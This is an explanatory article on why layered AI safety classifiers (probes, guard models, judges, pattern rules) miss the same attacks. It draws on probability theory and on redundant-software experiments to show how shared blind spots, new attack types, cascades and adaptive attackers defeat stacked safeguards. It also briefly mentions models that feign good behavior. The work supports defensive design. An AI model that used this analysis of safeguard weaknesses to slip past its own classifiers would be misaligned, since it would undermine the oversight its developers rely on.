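# Correlated failures among ensembles of specialized safety classifiers

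## What specialized safety classifiers are and what it means for them to fail together

A safety classifier is a model or a rule that labels a prompt, a response or a planned action of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Developers add classifiers to large language models because models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some of them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers around one of the company's models as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. If one of these classifiers flags something, a less capable model answers instead. Other systems may cut the answer off, halt an agent or call in a human reviewer.

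A developer can train one classifier on all known kinds of abuse (a generalist) or build specialists, each for a single type of attack or harm, and count on one of them to catch what another misses. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invoke the "swiss-cheese" model, in which every slice has holes but few holes go all the way through a stack. Stacking safeguards works only if they fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observe that papers on language model security consistently recommend stacking, but that none had measured whether any pair of safeguards meets this condition.

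Classifiers fail together when they all let through the same harmful input. One such input matters little, but if they all miss a whole class of harmful inputs, they have a shared blind spot, and adding another classifier with the same blind spot will not catch those inputs.

### What a classifier reads

The simplest arrangement is a classifier that reads the user's prompt. It can stop a request before the protected model starts to answer, but a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training forbids, may look harmless. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a second classifier that reads the response as the model writes it and can stop the output partway through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later found attacks that got past this second classifier because the response made sense only alongside the prompt. To catch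 these attacks, they used an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the protected model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word.

When the model is an agent that can run commands or edit files, a classifier can also check each proposed action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one that looks for destructive actions such as mass deletions. Agents need this check because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. A classifier that reads only the user's prompt can't detect this attack, because the prompt itself is harmless.

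A classifier can only catch problems that are detectable from its input. Two classifiers that read only the response therefore share a weakness, no matter how differently their developers trained them.

### Kinds of classifier

Pattern rules are the simplest kind. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a layer of 174 of them, each of which searches the text of an agent's proposed action for a fixed pattern. Rules take little compute, and anyone can see why one fired. But Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defenses, that rules perform poorly on new techniques that match no existing pattern.

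A guard model is a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier for text. *AgentTrust* (2026) mentions two from Meta. Llama Guard, built on a language model with seven billion parameters, labels prompts and responses against a taxonomy of harms. Prompt Guard is smaller and detects prompt injection and jailbreak attacks.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and only later turned them into monitors. Probes need very little extra computation, since the protected model has already done most of it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a simple probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion. The objection to probes used to be their accuracy, but *Monitoring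 Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in transcripts of agents at work, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, at a setting that flags at most 5% of harmless transcripts.

That text-reading competitor is an example of the last kind, the language-model judge, which is a general-purpose model that receives instructions and a case and returns a verdict. Yang's judges could answer allow, warn, block or review, where "review" sends the case to a human. Judges are the best at understanding context and usually the most expensive.

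### Three ways to divide the work

Designers specialize safety classifiers by attack type, type of harm or mechanism, and discussions of "specialized" classifiers can easily confuse the three. Suppose someone wants ransomware and hides the request inside fiction. The harm is malware, the attack is the fictional disguise, and the mechanism for examining the text might be a rule, a guard model or a probe. A system divided by harm relies on its malware classifier, while one divided by attack type relies on its detector for disguised requests. A system divided by mechanism runs all its classifiers on the request, and each checks for different evidence.

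Attack types differ by technique. Wang and colleagues sort jailbreaks into hand-written prompts, prompts found by an optimization program, prompts generated by another language model, disguised requests, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Some defenses work against only one of these types. For example, a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability catches the unreadable strings that certain optimization programs produce, but Wang and colleagues judge that it works only against those strings.

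Policy determines how classifiers are divided by harm. Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity classifiers around Claude Fable 5 lists fraud, cheating in games and cryptocurrency theft as outside their scope. Separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope topics, and the company does not consider the others harmful. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an engineering reason for dividing this way. A single model that must learn the boundaries of every kind of harm at once tends to blur them. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission has acted unsafely, but its action may not fit any definition of harmful content or hacking. The paper's system, RouteGuard, has five specialists: for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks.

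Dividing safeguards by mechanism is meant to make their failures less correlated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". The hope is that a separately trained classifier will flag a request that the model fails to refuse.

Real deployments combine these approaches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers that use different mechanisms (trained refusals, safety classifiers, and detection after the fact), as well as classifiers for a different danger, unauthorized actions that the model takes on its own.

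### From several verdicts to one decision

A classifier can miss a harmful input and let it through, or raise a false alarm and block a harmless one. Most classifiers give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A more precise classifier later cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%.

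The any-flag rule blocks an input if at least one classifier flags it. A harmful input then gets through only if every classifier misses it, but a single mistaken flag blocks a harmless one, as Yang points out. Three classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless inputs will together block close to 3% if their mistakes fall on different inputs. Production systems can tolerate far fewer false alarms. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues list that increase, along with the computing cost, among the things that limited the system's use. A developer who adds classifiers under an any-flag rule will therefore have to raise their thresholds, and each classifier will then miss more harmful inputs than it did alone.

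If the scores are averaged, two moderate scores can lead to a block, but a low score from one classifier may also offset a high score from the other and prevent one.

In a cascade, a small classifier screens every input and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe for the first stage. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those inputs the system averages the probe's score with a guard model's. This saves a lot of compute, but unlike an any-flag rule, a cascade gives the defender no second chance to catch an attack that the first stage rates as harmless, because the second stage never receives it.

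RouteGuard's router reads a conversation and sends it to whichever of the five experts seem relevant. The system reports every violation that any of them finds. If the router picks no expert, the conversation passes as safe.

### The multiplication argument

The case for stacking classifiers rests on multiplying their miss rates. If three classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, the second lets through a tenth of what the first missed and the third a tenth of what remains, so together they miss 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form, in which an attack's probability of success is the product of the layers' miss rates, and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang applies the argument to measured rates and calculates that a rule layer that misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and a judge that misses 10.5% should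 together miss about 1.4%.

The figure "one in ten of those" is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that attacks which got past the first classifier are no harder for the second than attacks in general. If instead all three classifiers miss exactly the same attacks, the second and third add nothing, and the joint miss rate (the share of harmful inputs that every classifier lets through) stays at 10%. With the same individual test scores, the joint miss rate can therefore be a hundred times higher than it would be if the misses were independent.

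Classifiers are likely to miss some of the same attacks. *SAGE* (2026) calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models, policy taxonomies or infrastructure fail together. Even when classifiers share none of these, some attacks are harder to recognize and tend to get past all of them. The overlap can be partial, though, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything the first admits. Correlated misses shrink this gain and make it very hard to estimate from the classifiers' individual scores.

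### Coverage and redundancy

The argument also makes the more basic assumption that all three classifiers can stop the attack, which is often false for specialized classifiers.

An ensemble might have one classifier for malware, one for biological weapons and one for fraud, each of which misses 10% of the attacks in its own field and all attacks outside it. Under an any-flag rule, the three together miss 10% of attacks, not the 0.1% that multiplying their miss rates would give, because only one classifier could have stopped each attack. This happens even though no classifier has malfunctioned. The system has coverage, meaning that every known type of attack has a detector, but it lacks redundancy, which requires several detectors able to stop each attack.

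The usual statistics can hide the difference. If attacks split evenly among the three fields, each specialist misses 70% of all attacks, and three independent classifiers with that miss rate would jointly miss 34%. The actual joint miss rate of 10% looks much better. The specialists' misses correlate negatively, because attacks outside one field often fall inside another's, so someone looking only at the correlation would conclude that the ensemble is diverse. Yet all three specialists would miss a fourth type of attack that none of them was built to detect.

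RouteGuard is close to a pure case of coverage. If an attack falls within one expert's field and the router recognizes that field, only that expert checks it. But about 35% of the unsafe examples in Mo and colleagues' benchmark violate more than one category, and these may reach two experts.

Training several mechanisms on the same harms provides redundancy, but it does not make their failures independent. Engineers outside computing have long insisted on this distinction. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, says that the failure of one barrier should not substantially raise the chance that another fails when needed. It adds that building the barriers differently helps but does not guarantee this.

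### Attackers, and what each kind of evidence can show

So far this section has treated attacks as a fixed population. That fits a static attacker, who prepares attacks in advance without regard to the defense in place, but an adaptive attacker knows the defense and adjusts the attack to it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers include both a fixed set of adversarial prompts and attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. In the second test, the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget, a far harsher standard than an average. Even a true joint miss rate of 0.1% would give someone with a thousand independent tries a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

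An adaptive attacker also benefits from transfer, which occurs when an input made to fool one model fools another as well. When transfer is strong, an attacker who defeats one classifier can defeat others in the ensemble without extra work.

Studies of joint failure use different designs to answer different questions, and their results are easy to confuse. Running several classifiers on the same labelled inputs gives an exact count of joint misses, but only for those inputs. Yang, who uses this design, says explicitly that the figures describe the test data and are not a worst case. Withholding one attack type from training shows how classifiers handle new attacks, to the extent that the withheld type differs from the rest. Experiments on redundant software, antivirus engines and image classifiers can test the general claim that separately built detectors fail separately, but their numbers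 may not apply to language.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three measurements with an adaptive attacker. The first attacks each safeguard separately, using prompts tuned to it, and shows whether the same harmful requests can get past all the safeguards with different prompts. The second gives every safeguard the same prompt and shows whether they all miss it, which is the quantity in the multiplication argument. The third attacks the assembled system and measures the risk its owner faces. These measurements are not interchangeable. For example, two classifiers may each miss an attack that the other would catch, so both look weak when tested alone even though together they would block both attacks.

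Red-teaming, in which a company pays skilled people to break its system, is a kind of attack on assembled systems and comes closest to real conditions. When a red team finds nothing, the result gives some evidence of how much skill and time a break requires, but little evidence of whether the classifiers' misses are independent, because one very good classifier surrounded by useless ones would produce the same result.

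## Probability theory: when do misses multiply?

Separately trained classifiers can still miss the same attacks, and multiplying their miss rates doesn't account for this overlap. Probability theory provides a term for it, and also explains where the overlap comes from and when a set of specialists could do better than multiplication predicts.

### The joint miss rate of two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers check the same harmful inputs, and the first misses a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. Give each classifier a 1 for every input it misses and a 0 for every input it catches. The product of the two marks is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂ from this average gives the covariance of the two marks. Dividing the covariance by their standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives their correlation, φ. Rearranging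 the terms gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

This is an identity, true of any two classifiers however they work. The multiplication argument is the special case φ = 0.

If both classifiers miss 10% of attacks and φ is 0.4, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.4 × 9%, or 3.6%, so both classifiers miss 4.6% of attacks. The second classifier misses 46% of the attacks that get past the first, compared with 10% of all attacks. Adding the second classifier still cuts the number of successful attacks by more than half, but a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would report 1%, less than a quarter of the true rate.

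A given φ matters more when the classifiers are more accurate. With φ = 0.1, two classifiers that each miss 10% jointly miss 1.9%, about twice the product of their miss rates. If each misses 1%, they jointly miss 0.11%, eleven times the product, and if each misses 0.1%, the joint rate is about a hundred times the product. A small correlation can therefore account for nearly all the joint misses of a very accurate pair.

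φ is also hard to read when the miss rates differ. Two classifiers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, and this puts a ceiling on φ. Yang gives it, for p₁ no larger than p₂, as

highest possible φ = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

If one classifier misses 2% of attacks and the other misses 40%, the ceiling on φ is 0.17. At that ceiling, the weaker classifier misses everything the stronger one misses and adds nothing, though someone who saw such a low φ might conclude that the two were almost unrelated. Yang therefore reports φ alongside its ratio to the ceiling, and Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing φ across pairs without a similar adjustment. φ also has a floor, which is −0.11 for two classifiers that each miss 10%, because the joint miss rate is already zero at that point.

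Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the identity applies only to classifiers that check the same input in parallel. If one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next one reads it, the second safeguard's miss rate on original prompts is the wrong number for the formula.

It also covers only pairs. Three classifiers that each miss 10% could be uncorrelated in every pairing, so that any two of them jointly miss exactly 1%, and all three together could still miss anything from 0% to 1%. Multiplication predicts 0.1%. No table of pairwise correlations settles where in that range they fall, so the joint misses of a larger set have to come from a direct count. (Yang goes on to convert such counts into a number of equivalent independent layers.)

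### Why separately built classifiers fail together

φ measures how much misses overlap but not why they do. The standard explanation comes from aerospace software. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make flight software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, asked what such teams could expect even if they shared nothing at all.

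Their model imagines the whole population of programs that competent teams might write. Some inputs are harder than others, and θ(x) is the share of that population that fails on input x. In the case of safety classifiers, θ(x) is the difficulty of attack x, meaning the share of classifiers developers might have built that would miss it. Building two classifiers independently amounts to drawing two at random from the population. For any one attack x, the chance that both miss is then simply θ(x)². Averaging over all attacks gives

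joint miss rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. E[θ] is the average miss rate of a single classifier, so the first term is what multiplication predicts. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every attack is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplying gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true figure is half of 16% plus half of 36%, or 26%. The coins match slightly more often than independent coins would because the same conditions act on both, even though neither coin influences the other.

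The effect can be much larger with attacks. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy, so that a typical classifier misses 3.7% of them, and 10% are hard, so that it misses 67%. Its overall miss rate is 10%. Two such classifiers, trained by independent developers on data with nothing in common, both miss 4.6% of attacks, the same as in the earlier example with φ = 0.4. An attack that gets past the first classifier is probably a hard one, so the second is much more likely than usual to miss it.

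*Modelling software design diversity*, a literature review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), gives a worked example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the actual figure is 0.37%, more than a hundred times as high. As Eckhardt and Lee also point out, a low failure rate is no sign of independence, because independence depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs.

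Adding classifiers lowers the joint miss rate more slowly than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. For n classifiers under an any-flag rule, the joint miss rate is the average of θⁿ. Ten classifiers facing the mix of easy and hard attacks above would jointly miss about 0.18%, whereas multiplying ten miss rates of 10% gives one in ten billion. If 1% of attacks have a difficulty of 1, every classifier in the population misses them, so the joint miss rate never falls below 1%.

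Eckhardt and Lee ran similar calculations for programs that vote, using a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable for flight software. They found that a system would need seventeen programs to reach the reliability that five would give if they failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) recall in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that the early literature used "independent" for three different things: teams that did not communicate, programs written separately, and failures that were statistically unrelated. Only the third justifies multiplying miss rates. OpenAI's separate training of refusals and classifiers is independence in the first two senses. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that even perfectly separate training would leave misses positively correlated unless all attacks were equally hard.

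The result describes the average over all pairs of programs that developers might build, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Two given programs might even fail on entirely different inputs without refuting the model. Engineers usually can't compute the variance in advance, because estimating the difficulty of one input takes many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the level of dependence on the actual system rather than assume it.

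### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager makes them work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B, and for one program from each the joint failure rate becomes

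E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance is now replaced by a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two fail together less often than the product of their failure rates predicts. Littlewood and colleagues summarize this as "what you find difficult, I may find easy".

The best theoretical case for specialists is that a classifier trained on disguised requests and one trained on prompt injection should tend to miss different attacks, whereas two generalists trained on the same mixture should tend to miss mostly the same ones.

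Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair never does worse than the average of a pair of A classifiers and a pair of B classifiers, because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative. Littlewood and Miller also show that when a single success is enough, as under an any-flag rule, it is best to spread a fixed number of programs as evenly as possible over all the available methods, all else being equal. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one beats a split of three, one and one.

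The condition "all else being equal" matters there because a different classifier may also be a worse one. In the earlier example, method A's classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, and pairs of them jointly miss 4.6%. Suppose method B's classifiers miss attacks independently of A's, but each misses half of all attacks. A mixed pair would jointly miss 5%, so the developer would do slightly better to build a second classifier with method A.

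Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for the set from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment and negative for the other. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one" and see no way to justify assuming it for a real system.

Software teams rarely know in advance which mistakes a method will prevent. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same equation to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. Security engineers know more than software teams do, because they can see which cues each detector uses and guess which attacks it will miss. Littlewood and Strigini call the deliberate use of such knowledge "tailored diversity", and say each layer of a defense should be strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others. They also expect detectors to have higher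 miss rates than well-tested software, because a detector can fail through the natural limits of its method as well as through bugs. Both points apply closely to safety classifiers.

To use this knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini split the joint miss rate by type of attack:

joint miss rate = sum over types of (share of type) × (A's miss rate on the type × B's miss rate on the type + covariance within the type)

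If either detector has the same chance of missing each attack of a given type, the covariance within that type is zero, and the rate at which both miss is the product of their individual miss rates. A designer can then evaluate the detectors separately, provided the test results include a miss rate for each type of attack, not just an overall average. Even when the covariance is unknown, the two detectors can't both miss a larger share of any attack type than the better one misses alone, which puts an upper limit on the whole system's miss rate.

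### Four specialists and a new type of attack

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help and how easily the benefit disappears. Four types of attack are equally common, and each has its own specialist classifier. Each specialist misses 5% of attacks of its own type and 60% of every other type. Within a type, the specialists' misses are independent.

For an attack of any known type, all four specialists miss with probability 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.1%. Multiplying their average miss rates, which are each 46%, would predict 4.6%. The joint miss rate is about a quarter of that prediction because the fourth specialist usually catches the attacks that the other three often miss.

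Now suppose 10% of attacks belong to a new type that each specialist misses 95% of the time. 81% of these attacks get past all four. The joint miss rate over all attacks rises to 9.1%, while multiplying the new average miss rates predicts 6.8%. The four classifiers did better than independence predicts before the new type was added, but now they do worse, and the new type accounts for about nine in ten of their joint misses. They lose their advantage once the new type makes up about 6% of attacks.

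The correlation φ between any two specialists is −0.08 before the new type appears and +0.02 afterwards. A developer who checked every pair would find almost no correlation either time, even though the share of attacks that get through has risen more than eightfold.

The illustration also suggests that reducing misses on the new type helps more than improving each specialist on its own type. Halving each specialist's miss rate on its own type, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers the joint rate only from 9.1% to 8.6%. Reducing the miss rate on the new type from 95% to 80% instead lowers the joint rate to 5.1%. The second improvement is harder to make on purpose, since nobody has examples of the new type to train on.

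Assuming independence within each type is optimistic. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies there too, because some disguised requests are better disguised than others. In the worst case, every attack that gets past its own specialist also gets past the other three. The joint miss rate is then 5% for the known types and 14% once the new type is added.

### How the combination rule changes the sums

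These calculations assume an any-flag rule. In a cascade, an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each of two stages misses 10% of attacks independently, the cascade misses 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%. Under an any-flag rule, the same two classifiers would miss 1%.

In a cascade, an attack gets through if either stage misses it, so correlated misses lower the overall miss rate, which is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint miss rate. If each stage misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 15.4% at φ = 0.4, but only 10% if both stages miss exactly the same attacks. Diversity between the stages, which helps under an any-flag rule, therefore makes a cascade miss more. A cascade needs a first stage that misses very little, which usually means letting that stage pass many harmless inputs to the second.

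A router that picks one specialist for each input adds its own errors to the specialist's. If the router sends 5% of attacks to a specialist that can't recognize them, and the right specialist misses 5% of the rest, nearly 10% get through.

Under an any-flag rule, false alarms add up. If each of the four specialists flags 1% of harmless inputs, together they block 3.9% when their errors are independent and 4% when the errors never coincide. To keep the total at 1%, a developer must hold each specialist to about 0.25%.

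Lowering the specialists' false alarm rates makes them miss more attacks, and how many more depends on how their scores are distributed. Suppose the scores for harmless inputs and for each type of attack follow bell curves of equal width. Cutting a specialist's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.25% then raises its miss rate from 5% to 12% on its own type of attack and from 60% to 77% on the others. The share of known-type attacks that every specialist misses rises from 1.1% to 5.5%.

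A developer could instead require two specialists to agree before blocking anything. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but it works poorly with specialists because only one of them can reliably detect an attack in its field. The table compares these options for the four specialists in the illustration.

| Rule | Misses, known types only | Misses, 10% of attacks new | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
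| Any flag, 1% false alarms each | 1.1% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Any flag, 0.25% false alarms each | 5.5% | 14% | 1.0% |
| Two flags needed, 1% false alarms each | 24% | 31% | 0.06% |
| Perfect router to one specialist, 1% false alarms each | 5.0% | 14% | 1.0% |

The second and fourth rows are nearly the same. With total false alarms held at 1%, running all four specialists on every input catches no more than sending each input to the right one, and it takes four times as much computation. Other numbers would give a different balance, and no real router is perfect. But the apparent gain from redundancy in the first row came largely from allowing four times as many false alarms. Comparisons with a generalist should also hold total false alarms equal, since a generalist can use the whole allowance on a single threshold.

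### Why diversity scores predict accuracy poorly

Machine learning researchers have proposed many scores for how different the classifiers in a set are, and a developer might hope to simply pick the set with the highest score. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) tested ten of these scores, including the correlation used here as φ.

In simulated teams, where all classifiers were about equally accurate and every pair about equally correlated, the scores predicted the gain from majority voting very well, with rank correlations above 0.93. In the second experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker dropped the requirement that all pairs be alike and listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each be right on 18 of 30 cases. For nine of the ten scores, the rank correlation with the accuracy of the vote fell to a little over 0.5.

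They then trained 14,700 teams of three simple classifiers on real data to tell malignant from benign breast masses, giving each member different measurements. Across eight methods of combining the classifiers, the correlation between any diversity score and the gain from combining them never exceeded 0.47. The highest correlation for majority voting was 0.38. They judged the scores to have "no useful predictive value" in this experiment.

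One reason is that many of the scores treat agreement on a right answer the same as agreement on a wrong one. Kuncheva and Whitaker imagine three classifiers, two always right and one always wrong, so the majority is always right. If one of the good classifiers becomes a copy of the bad one, the majority is always wrong, yet one of the ten scores gives both teams its highest rating. Averaging over pairs also loses information, as in the example of the four specialists. Finally, real teams tend to resemble one another, so the differences in accuracy to predict are small.

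The value of diversity also depends on the combination rule. One of the 563 teams has three members that are slightly negatively correlated and each right 60% of the time, but its majority vote is right only 57% of the time. At least one member is right in every case, so if the cases were attacks, an any-flag rule would catch all of them, while a majority vote would catch fewer than any single member.

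The measures closest to a count of shared errors did best. In a related study of two data sets, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two of ten measures correlated reasonably well with accuracy. One was the "double fault", the share of cases that both classifiers in a pair get wrong. For harmful inputs, this is the pair's joint miss rate. Shipp and Kuncheva were not surprised, since the two measures are indirectly connected to the accuracy they were meant to predict. A developer with enough labelled attacks to compute a diversity score could use the same attacks to count the joint misses of the whole set of classifiers under the rule it will run.

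### Mapping shared conditions of failure

Counting requires data, and for some dangers there is none yet. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) try to find shared weaknesses by argument. They study alignment techniques, the methods developers use to try to make a model safe in the first place, rather than classifiers, and they deliberately leave out monitoring. They judge whether each of seven possible failure conditions would undermine each of seven techniques.

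Three techniques take few extra resources and fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three fail under the same five conditions: capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; the model learns early on to feign good behavior; narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly; judging an answer is no easier than producing one; or the safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. They attribute the overlap to the training process the techniques share. A developer who used all three would therefore get little more protection than from using one.

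Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations. Each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, but dangerous generalization threatens six of the seven techniques, including these two.

The exercise resembles Littlewood and Strigini's split by type of attack, with conditions in place of types. It lacks two numbers that the formula needs, which are how likely each condition is and how often each technique would fail under it. The number of shared weaknesses doesn't measure correlation, because two techniques that share five improbable conditions may be safer together than two that share one probable condition. Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory", and their table and text are inconsistent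 in places. For example, they describe one technique in the text as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but mark it in the table as prone to neither.

Still, the same kind of map would be easy to draw for a set of safety classifiers. Parts of it need no experiment, because listing what each classifier reads is enough to show some of the weaknesses they share.

### A distribution that no attacker chooses

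Every average in this theory is taken over a distribution of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs arrive independently and that their distribution never changes. This is a fair approximation for a flight computer, because the weather doesn't change in response to the software.

Littlewood and Strigini reject the objection that probability has no place in security because attacks are deliberate. They argue that the attacker may know what is coming but the system's owner does not, and that probability is the right way to describe the owner's uncertainty. This seems correct, but it doesn't make the distribution of attacks stable. They concede this, noting that attackers control the mix of attacks and may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until somebody closes it.

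In the illustration, the four specialists miss 9.1% of attacks when a tenth are of the new type. If attackers notice what works and half of all attacks become new, the specialists miss 41%. If all attacks are new, they miss 81%, which makes the defense nearly useless even though none of the classifiers has changed. In that last case every attack is equally difficult, which meets Eckhardt and Lee's condition for independence, so multiplying the individual miss rates again gives exactly the right joint miss rate.

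An attacker who can choose individual inputs, not just their types, does even more damage, because the single worst case then matters rather than the average over attacks. If the classifiers always give the same verdict on the same input, the attacker needs only one harmful input that they all miss and can reuse it repeatedly. A joint miss rate of 0.1% means that such inputs are rare in the test data, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to find.

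The effort needed to defeat a set of classifiers depends on how much of the work of defeating one carries over to the next. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's thirteen root name servers, which translate website names into addresses. An intruder who had to guess a separate password for each server would need about thirteen times the effort of breaking into one, but a flaw common to all of them would let the intruder break into all thirteen with hardly more effort than one. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini later included the attacker's effort in quantitative models of redundancy, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*. The joint miss rate doesn't measure this effort, so two sets of classifiers with the same rate can take very different amounts of work to defeat.

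## Experiments on redundant software and antivirus engines

The difficulty model predicts that separately written programs will fail on many of the same inputs. In the mid-1980s, many engineers assumed that such programs would fail independently, and the Airbus A310 already used two of them to control its slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

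### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, with a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults everywhere. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

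Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The overlap varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Other pairs never failed on the same input.

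About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not the specification.

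Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programs with different faults also sometimes failed together, and Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) explained how this can happen in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Comparing designs or training data may therefore be an unreliable way to judge whether safety classifiers fail independently.

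### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of redundant programming, rejected the result, as did three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. They also cited UCLA's own experiment with six programs in six languages, which had revealed very few identical faults.

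In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults instead of joint failures, and so had never tested whether failures were independent. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. Knight and Leveson's own programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

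Their best answer was a replication, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group led by David Eckhardt, which included Kelly, took 20 programs produced at four universities in a NASA-led project and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The argument continued, and years later Lyu, writing with Cai and Vouk, still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

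One of Joseph's objections was that only similar errors should count, because programs that fail in different ways produce different outputs, and a voting system can notice the disagreement. This objection does not apply to safety classifiers that answer only "harmful" or "harmless", because two classifiers can miss an attack for different reasons and still give the same wrong answer.

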